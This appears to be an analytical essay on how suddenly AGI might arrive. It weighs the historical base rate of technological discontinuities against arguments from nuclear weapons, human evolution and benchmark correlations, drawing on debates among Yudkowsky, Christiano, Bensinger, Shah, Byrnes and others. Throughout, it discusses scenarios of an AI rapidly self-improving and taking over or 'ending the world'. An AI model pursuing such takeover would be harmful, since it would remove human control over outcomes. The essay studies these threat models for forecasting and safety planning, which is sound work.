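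Yudkowsky also uses bottlenecks to explain why world output grows so smoothly. Output is the sum of a vast number of small things, and production has so many stages that a leap in one barely moves the total. Astral Codex Ten supports Christiano with a chart of British output in which even the industrial revolution looks like part of a smooth exponential curve. But Yudkowsky would expect output to grow smoothly until an AI can do without the human economy altogether, so such a curve does little to show which of them is right.

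### What AI Impacts and Google DeepMind conclude

AI Impacts reviewed eleven arguments for expecting a jump near AGI. None of them convinced it that a large jump is more likely in AI than the "extremely low base rate for all technologies" implies, though it regards the question as open.

In several of its replies, AI Impacts argues that the feature that supposedly makes AI special is common but jumps are rare, so the feature can't often cause jumps. One argument for jumps, for example, is that a self-driving car safe enough to replace a human driver might be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when such cars become common. AI Impacts answers that something similar should happen whenever one kind of process replaces another, which is not very rare. It gives much the same reply to the idea that intelligence may rest on one simple discovery, since people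 have discovered plenty of simple things before.

These replies work well against arguments based on features that AI shares with other technologies to about the same degree, but they are weaker if AI has much more of a feature than anything in the record. AI Impacts considers one possible example, that AI would overtake human beings, while technologies seldom overtake anything so widespread and important. It replies that there may be no single moment of overtaking, because people differ in skill and machines will overtake them at different times on different tasks.

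The phrase "extremely low" is also out of date. AI Impacts used it when it had verified about five jumps of more than ten years, far fewer than it eventually found. Even the corrected rate of about 8 per cent is low rather than extremely low. The conclusion that AI is no more likely to jump than other technologies could still be right, but a forecaster who adopts it should use the later numbers.

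Google DeepMind uses the base rate to help justify its safety plans. Its 2025 safety paper assumes that general AI ability will rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, data and research effort, without large jumps relative to those inputs. If that is right, the company can test and correct its safety methods on each generation of models, and prepare for dangerous abilities shortly before they arrive. Its methods would not yet have to work on an AI of unlimited power.

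The assumption allows for some surprises, as long as they are rare enough to handle with reasonable resources and limited to narrow abilities. It also requires that no model go from being completely unable to do a task to doing it reliably in a single step. DeepMind uses the bottleneck argument again here to argue that a jump would do limited damage. It reasons that the worst harms require complex plans, so an AI that leaps ahead in one skill would still be held back by its other skills.

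DeepMind's first reason for the assumption is the historical record, for which it cites the search by AI Impacts. It expects jumps to be rare in any field where people work hard to improve something, because they divide the work into many smaller problems and solve the easy ones first. AI now has thousands of researchers and billions of dollars a year, so it should be one of these fields. DeepMind also relies on evidence from AI itself, including that scores on broad benchmarks rise fairly predictably as computing power grows.

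DeepMind finds thresholds the most plausible of the proposed causes of a future jump. Reasoning might, for instance, become coherent enough to make many new abilities possible at once. But it argues that other fields have thresholds too, and progress in them still seldom jumps. It accepts that the outside view may fail if a very different approach replaces the present one, but says it would then have to rethink its plans anyway.

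The historical evidence does not quite match DeepMind's assumption, however. AI Impacts measured jumps against time, whereas DeepMind assumes only that progress is smooth relative to inputs, not calendar time. If AI took over AI research, its capabilities might jump decades ahead of their past trend but still be in line with the amount of research being done. Some historical jumps may also have been unsurprising given how much their builders spent. The record may therefore overstate how often technologies jump relative to inputs, but it is not evidence that people would have time to react.

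### Do large budgets prevent jumps?

If investment makes progress smooth, jumps should come mostly from small, neglected fields. The Wright brothers fit this well. Christiano points out that their aeroplane had to improve greatly before it was important, that aviation grew into an industry as it did, and that the low value of early aeroplanes helps explain why so few people worked on them. Rob Bensinger, who took part in the discussion, suggested that everyone could see the opportunity but knew it would not make them rich.

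Christiano regards the Wright brothers' aeroplane as an innovation, and thinks innovations usually start small and have large effects only after an industry has grown up around them. He considers current AI a stereotypical industry. Yudkowsky thinks AGI may be more like the aeroplane. The prototypes the Wrights built before their first powered aeroplane were not powered aeroplanes that flew 80 per cent slower.

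It is hard to judge how small the field was, because the answer depends on where its boundary is drawn. Hardly anyone was working seriously on powered aeroplanes in 1903, but many more people were working on flight if balloons and airships count. After almost any jump, someone could define the field narrowly enough to make it look neglected. If a small group built AGI by an unusual method, Christiano's supporters could say afterwards that the method had been a neglected field. The claim about investment can be properly tested only if its supporters specify the field in advance.

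Progress has jumped in heavily funded fields. In Nuño Sempere's sample of 50 technologies, the big jumps include wartime radar and, according to his table in the comments on *conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, spaceflight at the start of the space race. These are only his quick judgements, and spaceflight started from nothing. But AI Impacts measured a large jump for the first intercontinental ballistic missile, which came out of the same US-Soviet rivalry.

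Most of the ten events behind the large robust jumps were expensive projects. Only the transatlantic flight and the superconductor look like possible exceptions, and the flight came in 1919, after a world war had turned aviation into an industry. A big budget can produce a jump directly by letting a builder skip the intermediate sizes. For example, someone who can pay for a ship five times as large as any other doesn't need to build one twice as large first.

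A jump also doesn't need a dominant share of an industry's money. Christiano estimates that the Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, took only a couple of per cent of munitions spending. In the 1940s, weapons were among the least neglected technologies in history.

Whether investment smooths progress therefore seems to depend on whether spending rises gradually, and whether several competitors are close to the frontier and can profit from intermediate steps. There was no market for slightly smaller pyramids, and wartime governments kept their weapons projects secret from the rivals who might have built a cheaper version first. Christiano similarly told Yudkowsky that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if the world went from $100 billion of AI research in total to $1 trillion in a single year.

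He attributes the success of DeepMind's programs at the board game Go to a sudden rise in effort. Individual programmers had set the standard in computer Go, and progress leapt when a large laboratory took up the problem. His best guess was that AlphaZero, the later of the two programs discussed, was about ten years ahead of the earlier trend, which would be a moderate discontinuity.

On this basis, Christiano predicted in 2021 that machine learning would "continue to get less jumpy as the field grows". He said that he expected to be right, and that being wrong could change his mind about how to forecast. He had already noticed that new ideas in deep learning were increasingly worth about as much as a modest increase in model size, with fewer big surprises.

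Evidence since then mildly supports his view. The first reasoning models and Claude Mythos Preview were each less than a year ahead of trend, compared with the ten years he estimated for Go. But Go is a single game, and averages over many tests are naturally smoother. The same improvement also equals fewer years of progress when the trend is steeper. A fair test would use the same measure throughout and compare the size of the improvements instead of the number of years they were ahead of trend.

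### When a close precursor has little impact

Yudkowsky can accept that a slightly worse AI will come first, but he mainly objects to the idea that it must be nearly as useful. He argues that a precursor with 95 per cent of the technology need not have even 10 per cent of the impact. He asks which earlier company had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value. He also knows of no cryptocurrency that appeared a year before Bitcoin with nearly all the same ideas and carried a tenth as many transactions. His most important example is the small biological difference between chimpanzees and humans.

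The business examples are not very strong. Online shops and currencies become more useful as more people use them, so one shop or currency tends to take most of its market, and a rival's small share is poor evidence of how good its technology was. But the general point is sound, because a small technical difference can have a large effect at either of two places.

A jump in ability can come from mostly known technology, and it may have little effect on the world. AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, consisted almost entirely of known parts, counting everything down to the matrix multiplication, yet it broke the trend in playing strength. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's second system for predicting the shapes of proteins, was good enough to start replacing other methods, and the first AlphaFold was not. Yet Yudkowsky thought in 2021 that neither had affected the wider world much. People could already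 design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the time went on approval and production, so a system that designed one in an hour would not have brought vaccines to patients noticeably sooner.

Yudkowsky also objects that a slightly worse version of a technology may come only shortly before the better one. In Chicago, a pile of uranium that could almost sustain a chain reaction existed only an hour before the first nuclear reactor that did. Christiano's argument requires the slightly worse AI to arrive early enough, and spread widely enough, to double the world economy before its successor appears. Yudkowsky thinks Christiano argues that precursors will exist but merely assumes that there will be years between them.

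Christiano has no strong view about how much technology a precursor must share with the system that follows it. He claims that earlier systems could do practically the same things as the AI that ends the world, only less well. If an AI can improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, he argues, then years earlier there was an AI that could have done so in a month, and that earlier AI would have taken over instead.

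The dispute then becomes how quickly the time an AI needs for takeoff falls. Christiano's natural guess is that it halves each year. Going from a month to a day takes about five halvings, so an AI that could take off in a day would come about five years after one that needed a month. Yudkowsky agrees that an AI able to take off in two years will precede one able to do it in two hours, but he doubts it will come more than two years earlier, as it must to finish first. Christiano's guess would put about 13 years between them, but he bases it on the current pace of progress in hardware and software, and no one has measured takeoff time itself. If AI cannot take off at all below some level of ability, as Yudkowsky believes, the time would fall from infinity to something short, and extrapolating from earlier systems would not predict the drop.

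The precursors could also be visible in revenue. Christiano argues that if a prototype can go from doing nothing to ending the world, then products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes appear suddenly too. Yudkowsky does not expect them to, largely because regulation would obstruct them. In his example, a company might have the technology for a true self-driving car, but permission to sell it could take several years longer than the same technology takes to end the world. Christiano and Ajeya Cotra reply that AI could bring huge gains in less regulated areas, such as factories, chip making, logistics and research.

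Steady growth in AI revenue would therefore fit both views, but a sharp rise in world economic growth would fit Christiano's better. He thinks it very likely that world output will grow by 10 per cent in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky said that if this happened clearly because of widespread AI, and not as a rebound from a pandemic, he would accept that it looked like the beginning of the future Christiano describes.

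## Can facts about intelligence override the historical base rate?

Christiano and Google DeepMind treat AI as one more technology that many people are trying to improve. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, thinks this is the wrong place to start. In a September 2021 discussion with Rohin Shah, he argued that the power of the first AGI depends on how general intelligence works. He thought we could therefore learn something about it from facts about computer science and human thought, but not from even a hundred facts about how little the first telescope or steam engine changed the world.

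### A superbomb foretold in 1800

Bensinger imagined an alien who tells someone in 1800 that totally new physics will one day let people build bombs able to level a city. The person must then estimate how likely the first such bomb is to ignite the atmosphere or destroy the Earth in some other way. Bensinger argued that anyone who dismisses sudden, vastly superhuman AI because nothing has had that much impact before should dismiss this possibility too. He thought that would be plainly wrong, because the bomb works by a different mechanism from gunpowder. Its power is therefore a question for physics, and the past sizes of boats and buildings are a "negligible input".

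Shah replied that if one technology in 20 has had some property, such as a sudden jump in something people care about, the person in 1800 should start at a probability of about 5 per cent and adjust as details come in. He would adjust for "entirely new physics", which is an important detail, but would not discard the reference class altogether. He also starts at about 5 per cent for AI, but has found no detail that should move him far from it.

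He compared the problem to guessing whether Alice, a stranger in the United States, has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. Someone who knows nothing else about her should put the chance below 10 per cent. That estimate should rise a little if she loves Halloween, and a lot if she runs a haunted house every year. The initial estimate is based entirely on other people's homes, but it is still the right place to start.

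Bensinger compared judging AI by the base rate for technologies to the reasoning of a customer in a bookshop who worries that it may not have a certain book because most shops sell no books at all. The customer is thinking at the wrong level of generality. Once we know that a project amounts to "inventing a new human", Bensinger said, the base rate for technologies "just goes out the window".

But the customer can ignore shops in general only because everyone has seen plenty of bookshops. The customer is still reasoning from a base rate, but for a narrower class, whereas the class of general intelligences has only one member. Human history also shows that general intelligence can have enormous effects, but the dispute is about whether machines will acquire it in one step. Someone could agree with Bensinger about how powerful AGI will be and still expect it to arrive gradually.

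Shah's method can also be used to calculate how strong a detail has to be to override the base rate. A probability of 5 per cent is odds of 1 to 19. If some feature is five times as common among technologies that jump as among those that don't, finding it in AI raises the odds to 5 to 19, a probability of about 21 per cent. The feature would have to be 19 times as common to make a jump as likely as not.

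Bensinger then changed the example to a bomb that uses processes like those in the Sun, which he considered a closer parallel because he was reasoning from a known phenomenon, human beings. Shah answered that a person in 1800 who thought the Sun was a very big fire should keep the estimate at 5 per cent, but someone who knew it could not be an ordinary fire should raise it. He saw no reason to think that the human brain differs in kind from the neural networks that recognise images.

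A commenter on the exchange pointed out that scientists eventually had strong evidence that the Sun was powered by something new. Before anyone knew of nuclear energy, physicists calculated how long the Sun could have shone by slowly collapsing under its own gravity, and geologists found that the Earth was older than that. Nobody has comparable evidence that a brain can't be a scaled-up version of the neural networks we already have.

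The disagreement is therefore mostly, as Shah said, about whether AGI is a scaled-up version of present AI. Bensinger accepted that facts he didn't know might show that AGI is mostly a bigger version of systems like GPT-3, or that a long chain of slightly less general systems will precede it. He wouldn't have been puzzled by someone who gave his kind of scenario a 25 per cent chance, but he objected to reaching 5 per cent simply because machine learning is a fairly efficient industry. Both men would let good evidence about AI settle the question, but they start from different assumptions while there is little of it.

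### What nuclear weapons are a precedent for

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case in which facts about how a technology worked made its past trend useless. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* finds that they increased explosive energy per unit of weight by as much as about 7,000 years of progress at the past rate would have. This result does not depend much on the choice of trend, since a linear trend, or an exponential one that leaves out early gunpowder, still gives over 3,000 years.

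AI Impacts thinks this jump came more directly from the huge gap between the energies of chemical and nuclear reactions than from the threshold people often associate with it, the minimum mass of fuel needed to sustain a chain reaction. The gap was so large that even a poorly designed nuclear bomb could be far more powerful than TNT. Nobody could have estimated the gap from the history of explosives, so on this measure Bensinger is right about what the person in 1800 should study.

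The cost of explosive power looks quite different. These are AI Impacts' estimates, the first four of them in 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | about $10,500 |
| Atomic bombs to 1946, cost of one more bomb | $16,800 |
| Atomic bombs to 1946, including development | $111,000 |
| American plan for 3,000 weapons, 2013 | $400 |

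The first atomic bombs were not clearly more cost-effective than conventional explosives, although the comparison is unfair to them because the 1920 prices for conventional explosives cover only the explosive material, not the rest of the bomb. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be continuous on the measures people care about most, because people search hard for improvements and there are many small ones to find. AI Impacts thinks the nuclear case gives this idea some support.

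The support is weak, because nobody had been searching for cheaper nuclear weapons. A few years before their first use, even physicists generally thought them impossible. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* notes that the United States tried to build them almost as soon as it realised they were feasible, which suggests that they were already worth building when people discovered them. If so, their arrival depended on the date of the discovery rather than on a gradual fall in cost. If physicists had made the discovery decades later, when industry was better able to exploit it, the first bombs might have been far cheaper than TNT, as well as far lighter, for the same explosive power. The discovery of a missing idea can therefore cause a jump even in a measure that people care about.

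In at least five of the ten events behind the large robust jumps, a new mechanism replaced an old one. Two telegraph cables and an aeroplane replaced ships, a missile replaced aircraft, and nuclear reactions replaced chemical ones. Most of the others, such as the *Great Eastern* and the George Washington Bridge, were much larger versions of familiar things. A new mechanism therefore looks relevant, as Shah says. But nobody has counted how many new mechanisms arrived without a jump, so we can't say how much a new mechanism should raise the estimated probability of one.

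Some new mechanisms did not produce a jump. The kind of transistor used in modern chips was invented in 1959, and computing per dollar kept improving at nearly the same rate. These transistors were at first slower and less reliable than the kind they later replaced. Thomas Savery's steam engine of 1698 was very inefficient, and Sadi Carnot worked out the theory of how efficient such an engine could be 126 years later. A new mechanism produces a jump when even a crude version greatly outperforms the best existing product. For AI to repeat the nuclear case, some undiscovered method would have to get far more ability out of the same computers than present methods do.

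### Humans and chimpanzees

Those who expect a jump believe that evolution has already found such a method. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives with broadly similar brains, but only humans have built reactors and gone to the Moon. If a small change in a brain can make that much difference, a small change in an AI might too.

Christiano replies that chimpanzees are nearly useless because evolution did not select them for usefulness. He argues that traits under selection change continuously, but other traits can change very quickly, as the features of a technology often do when nobody is trying to improve them. AI developers will be trying to make AI useful, so its usefulness should rise more steadily. AI Impacts similarly thinks that if something had selected for human-like success, there could have been animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like humans but somewhat less capable.

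Christiano also argues that the human case can support a jump only so far. Suppose intelligence does improve smoothly when someone is optimising it, and let p be the probability that evolution was optimising for something else in the way he describes. If that would make a gap like the one between chimpanzees and humans unsurprising, the smooth view predicts the gap with a probability of about p or more. The rival view can't predict it with a probability above 1. So:

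factor by which the gap raises the odds of a jump ≤ 1 / p

If p is one third, the human case can at most triple the odds, which would raise Shah's 5 per cent to about 14 per cent.

In his line-by-line comments on Christiano's essay, included in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky calls Christiano's reply an argument from ignorance because it says that evolution's circumstances were different and then goes back to assuming smooth progress. He thinks chimpanzees are useless because they are not general. Building the first nuclear plant takes physics, chemistry and metallurgy. None of our ancestors needed these fields, but selection for chipping flint axes, making water pouches and outwitting rivals happened to produce brains that could learn all of them. Natural selection did not have time to add many genes, so he concludes that a small addition to a chimpanzee's design must be able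 to make many fields learnable at once.

This is a good answer to part of Christiano's reply. Small changes with very wide effects seem to exist, whatever evolution was selecting for. But it doesn't follow that AI developers will find one before they find less general designs that are already valuable. Yudkowsky accepts that some other technology of thought could develop more smoothly, and that gradient descent, which trains a neural network through many small corrections, is somewhat closer to this than evolution was. In 2021 he described GPT-3 as general in a shallow way, covering a wide range of problems but less deeply than a chimpanzee. Language models have since become useful in many fields through a series of improvements, none of them comparable to the step from chimpanzees to humans. This fits Christiano's expectation better than Yudkowsky's, though the doubling of world output that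 Christiano predicts has not happened.

Individual brainpower may also explain less of human success than the argument assumes. In the 2021 discussion, Jaan Tallinn summarised the gradualist view that human brains only reached the threshold at which culture could accumulate, and that accumulated culture then produced the spaceship. People probably had roughly modern brains for tens of thousands of years before anyone built one. On this view, much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees consists of knowledge that people gathered slowly and passed on.

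For AI, this could be evidence for or against a sudden jump. A model can train on human culture, which took thousands of years to form. One commenter on the discussion suggested that a model only just able to pick out the useful parts of that culture and use them to think better might improve very rapidly. But present models already get much of their ability from human writing, so a later model that used it better would start from a higher level of ability.

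Christiano has another explanation of why humans look like a sudden success. He guesses that our ancestors were clever enough to transform the world within a few hundred thousand years, about as long as evolution took to improve their thinking meaningfully. A cleverer successor species would have overtaken them if they had needed much longer, and a less clever predecessor would have got there first if they had needed much less time. The first species to transform the world would then be the first whose own progress outran evolution, and its brain need not have been a leap beyond its ancestors'. Christiano is less sure of this than of the same reasoning applied to AI, because evolution wasn't optimizing for that result.

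### Choosing a reference class

Yudkowsky said that natural selection, humans and AGI "form an obvious set". Each can be seen as a new way of producing designs. He added that the three differ too much, and provide too little data, for a proper outside view. Christiano asked why the set didn't include modern AI and *Homo erectus*, or even chimpanzees. With them included, the set looks more like a series of gradual differences.

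Yudkowsky calls this kind of dispute "reference class tennis". His essay *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* describes three rival classes that give three different forecasts about self-improving AI:

- One writer on the forum LessWrong put it among beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had never once come true. The forecast is that nothing will happen.
- The economist Robin Hanson put it with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which brought faster growth. By extrapolating from them, he forecast an economy that doubles every week or two.
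- Yudkowsky would put it with the origin of life and the change from evolution's designs to human ones. He takes the lesson to be that anyone who expects things to go on much as before will look far too cautious.

Whichever forecast came true, its supporters could say afterwards that the right reference class had been obvious. The same problem arises with cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them. According to a comment in *Meta question here*, cryonics looks hopeless if it is grouped with other promises of a vastly longer life, such as religious afterlives and the alchemists' elixir. Its supporters would rather compare it with medical treatments based on accepted scientific theory.

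In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), Yudkowsky argued that an outside view needs data close to "independent and identically distributed", like repeated draws from one barrel. He added that analogies don't meet this standard and that people tend to choose them after deciding what the answer should be. The 38 trends that AI Impacts studied fail the standard, since they include things as different as bridges and superconductors. The comparison with human evolution also fails it, because it is a single case. One critic pointed out that refusing to use similar cases still puts AI in a class, that of questions best answered by ignoring similar cases.

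Hanson denied that he had been trying to end the argument. He thinks inside and outside views differ only in degree, and that forecasters should examine how reliable the concepts behind a forecast, including "intelligence" and "self-improving", have been in the past. Yudkowsky suggested removing the labels and asking how much the events alone imply about AI. Both suggestions are more useful than looking for a single correct reference class.

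A forecaster who can't decide between classes can also take a weighted average of their estimates. If technologies have a 5 per cent chance of a jump and get 80 per cent of the weight, and transitions like the rise of humans have a 50 per cent chance and get the other 20 per cent, the average is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 50 = 14 per cent. But 10 of those 14 points come from the second class, and its 50 per cent estimate is a guess.

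Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, worried about abandoning base rates. If he assigned more than a 5 per cent chance to the kind of jump that Bensinger and Yudkowsky describe, he didn't see how to avoid doing the same for countless startups' claims that they are about to revolutionise an industry. Many of those claims sound plausible when judged on their details, and they too depend on facts about some physical domain. He mentioned Peter Thiel, a phenomenal investor who had backed many physical-technology startups with grand visions. As far as Karnofsky knew in 2021, none had come close to achieving its vision.

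This worry can be tested. If a forecaster gives each of 100 such claims a 5 per cent chance, and the estimates are right and the claims independent, the probability that all of them fail is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. Forecasters who rely on inside views should therefore record how often those views have been right.

Bensinger could answer that general intelligence has already taken over the world once, while no coffee company has. This does set AI apart from most startups, and Karnofsky himself thought there were good reasons to take the idea of AI taking over the world more seriously than a typical startup's claims. But a precedent in nature shows only that something is possible. Fusion releases enormous amounts of energy in the Sun, but decades of work on fusion power have not produced a sudden breakthrough into cheap electricity.

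Yudkowsky accused the gradualists of applying gradualism selectively. He had heard that Steve Jobs searched for a successor even 90 per cent as good as himself and failed, despite having almost unlimited money to offer. If billions of people with nearly the same brain design don't include a near-equal of Jobs, he asked, why should the leading AI project have close rivals? Christiano answered that the history of AI and other technologies is a much closer guide to AI than the search for a chief executive. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, thought ordinary statistics could explain the case, because very few people are near the top in several traits at once. He used data on lead times in innovation to predict that the leaders in a new technology will be months to a few years ahead. The story about Jobs was second-hand, and the gap between two people is a poor model of the gap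 between successive versions of a product.

### What history can still show

Richard Ngo sees three ways in which the history of other technologies could be informative about AI. Those technologies may be similar to AI. Even if they aren't, their history shows how people make discoveries and how they misjudge new technologies. Ngo found Bensinger's case against the similarity fairly persuasive, but he thought there could be deep similarities that nobody understands yet, since the laws of statistics, for example, apply in many fields.

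Bensinger accepted little of this. He argued that someone in 1800 who knew that great leaps of insight are rare could have inferred almost nothing from that about a nuclear bomb's explosive power, whether the bomb was easy or hard to develop. Knowing that people overrate new inventions would have been hardly more useful, because other biases may push the other way, and even rough physics would have helped more than weighing biases against each other.

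His reply is more convincing about explosive power than about suddenness. The energy in uranium is the same however people discover it, but the ability of the first AGI may depend heavily on how its developers build it, because many small insights produce many intermediate systems. So if Ngo is right that great leaps are rare, their rarity is evidence against a jump.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thinks such arguments would go better without the words "outside view". *Taboo “Outside View”* lists things he has heard people call by that name, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a bias, averaging several methods and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. A forecasting model by Ajeya Cotra appears both on this list and on his list of things people call an inside view. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses of the term involve a reference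 class. He complains that the good evidence for reference classes gives undeserved authority to everything else on the list, and he asks people to name the method they are using.

Two reviewers of the essay defended the old terms. One found the distinction useful and thought misuse was a poor reason to give up a word. The other thought the methods on the "outside" list do have something in common, since they are ways to look for patterns, while those on the "inside" list are ways to look for mechanisms.

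Kokotajlo describes an analogy as a reference class with lower standards, in which there can be fewer cases and weaker similarities. By that definition, the comparisons with human evolution and nuclear weapons are both analogies. The two samples of technologies, with 38 trends and 50 histories, are large enough to yield a frequency, but their members resemble AI only loosely. The 5 per cent figure therefore deserves less trust than Kahneman's figure for curriculum teams, but more than a conclusion drawn from either analogy.

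### Is AGI present AI scaled up?

The most detailed recent case for a sharp break is Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). Byrnes, who studies how AI might work like a brain, believes large language models will never become superintelligent. He expects someone to find a different, much more powerful method, which he calls brain-like AGI. He thinks that once this method does anything impressive, it will need only about 0 to 30 person-years of further research to produce superintelligence, and that this will take at most around two years. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the same progress takes millions of person-years. He also guesses that training a human-level system will take about one gaming graphics card.

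His main evidence is the human cortex, the outer part of the brain. He regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm that is repeated across about 100 million similar units and must be simple enough for our rather small genome to specify. People have used the cortex, with its design unchanged, to invent farming, science and rockets. Nobody knows how it works, so at least one powerful learning method remains undiscovered.

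Byrnes concedes that, in technologies with extreme profit potential, sudden breakthroughs that someone could have made many years earlier are rather rare. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Suitcases are a modest example, but they show that people can overlook a simple and profitable idea for a long time.

He also pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. He argued that a proof might be simple in hindsight, and that the secret of intelligence might be too. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's language model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a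 computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Byrnes's point about prizes still holds, because the conjecture had been open since 1859. But he had also predicted that language models would remain everyday research aids, like search engines and programming tools. Alpöge guided the approach but said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). That is well beyond what an everyday aid can do, and it is substantial evidence against Byrnes's view of how far present methods can go.

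Progress in language models also reduces the jump a new method could cause, because the new method would have to beat the best AI available when it appears. Byrnes himself says his new method will struggle to attract attention or money until it can do things that language models can't. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* expects a slower takeoff partly because developers could combine a new method with language models, which would smooth the transition. Another commenter sees no strong reason to expect something much better within five or ten years if language models are a dead end, given how long neuroscientists have already been studying the brain.

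Present AI could still lack something important. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that AI companies were paying for environments to train models to use web browsers and Excel. He argues that this would soon be pointless if the models were close to learning on the job as people do. His argument suggests that models may need more than further training of this kind to learn that way, but not that adding the missing part would produce a jump.

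AGI might also require something between "present AI scaled up" and "entirely new physics". Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists six landmark discoveries behind today's language models, including neural networks in the 1950s, the transformer in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022 and long chains of reasoning in 2024. Three of the six date from 2017 or later, so if AGI needs another change of that size, that change may not be far off. It also need not cause a large jump, since the first models to use long chains of reasoning were less than a year ahead of trend.

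Byrnes's scenario needs a discovery much further from present methods than any of the last three on that list. The scenario is hard to rule out by watching AI products, because he expects the new method to look unimpressive until shortly before it becomes superintelligent. Progress on the method would be easier to see in research. Language models learn mainly by imitating huge amounts of human text, whereas deaf children in Nicaragua created a sign language without a grammatical one to copy. An AI that could do something similar would be a much better reason to move away from 5 per cent than any historical evidence from technologies such as ships and bridges.

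## Does AI's generality set it apart from the narrow trends in the record?

Most of the measures behind the historical base rate track one thing at a time, such as the span of a bridge or the speed of an aircraft. The George Washington Bridge broke the trend in bridge spans without changing ships or telegraphs. But people use the same intelligence to do chemistry, draft contracts and plan wars. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, points out that human brains of essentially constant design have produced all the technology in known history. If machines acquire an ability that broad, a single improvement in it could raise hundreds of skills at once, including the ones people would need to respond. We can't estimate how often that happens from a record of single measures.

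The usual reply is that broad measures are smoother than narrow ones. AI Impacts expects the distance travelled per dollar to be jumpier for one brand of scooter than for all scooters, and smoother still for all transport. Similarly, the number of people using a particular version of an operating system leaps when the company releases it, but the number using any operating system does not. On this view, a base rate taken from narrow trends overstates the chance of a jump in something as broad as general AI.

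### When averaging works

In a simple model, general ability is the average of twenty skills that all improve at the same steady pace. If the skills are independent and one leaps ahead by 100 years of progress, the average rises by only 100 ÷ 20 = 5 years, too little to count as even a moderate discontinuity. But if all twenty depend entirely on one underlying ability, a 100-year leap in that ability raises the average by the full 100 years. If each skill depends half on the shared ability and half on training of its own, the same leap raises the average by 50 years.

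How often the average jumps also depends on how the skills are connected. Suppose each of the twenty independent skills has a 0.1 per cent chance of a 100-year jump per year, the average rate for the trends in the record. The average then takes a five-year step in about 2 per cent of years. If there is instead one shared ability with the same 0.1 per cent chance, the average takes a 100-year step in 0.1 per cent of years. The expected gain from jumps is the same either way:

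0.02 × 5 = 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 years of progress per year

A shared ability therefore doesn't make AI jumpier overall. It replaces fairly frequent small steps with a rare large one. Generality removes the smoothing that averaging would give and makes any jump more serious, but it doesn't justify estimating a higher chance of a jump than the base rate for a single trend. That would require evidence that the shared ability is itself unusually likely to jump.

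### How closely AI abilities move together

AI models that score well on one test tend to score well on others. Epoch AI measured the rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks in a set of 17. Rank correlation is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73. It was 0.79 for tests of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for tests of different kinds.

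Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found an even closer connection in a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard. Across twelve benchmarks and 96 model configurations, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with a mean correlation of 0.79, and a single component captured 79 per cent of the variation in scores. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks that require tools. About 77 per cent of the variation in a model's score on one of these four could be predicted from its average score on the other eleven benchmarks.

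Other collections of tests give similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that one factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) covers twelve tests meant for AI that deals with the physical world. Model rankings on these tests have a correlation of 0.95 with rankings on general tests. Even a test of reading documents predicts a model's physical ranking about as well as the physical tests predict each other.

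None of this proves that there is one underlying ability. Scores on different tests may rise together because newer AI models are better than older ones at nearly everything, just as children's shoe sizes and vocabularies both increase with age. Epoch AI warns that tests covering models from many years will tend to agree for this reason. Almost any test would rank GPT-2 XL, from 2019, below Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor. Removing the effect of date lowers that factor's share of the variation that tests have in common from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, although the margin of error is wide enough that the true fall could be zero.

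Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that could produce such scores. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers improve them all because customers want them all. The averaging reply holds only in the contingent world, and benchmark scores look much the same in both.

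There is some evidence for each. Early language models learned only to predict the next piece of text on fairly unselected web pages, yet they overtook specialised systems on many language tasks, as one would expect in a deep world. But Epoch AI found a second, much weaker component in its benchmark data, which separated models that were good at long computer tasks but poor at vision and mathematics. The models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, had concentrated on coding. Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which would be less necessary if one ability governed everything. Claude is no longer weak at mathematics. Understanding AI reported that Levent Alpöge used it to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. But the improvement could have come from a general advance or from Anthropic's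 work on mathematics specifically.

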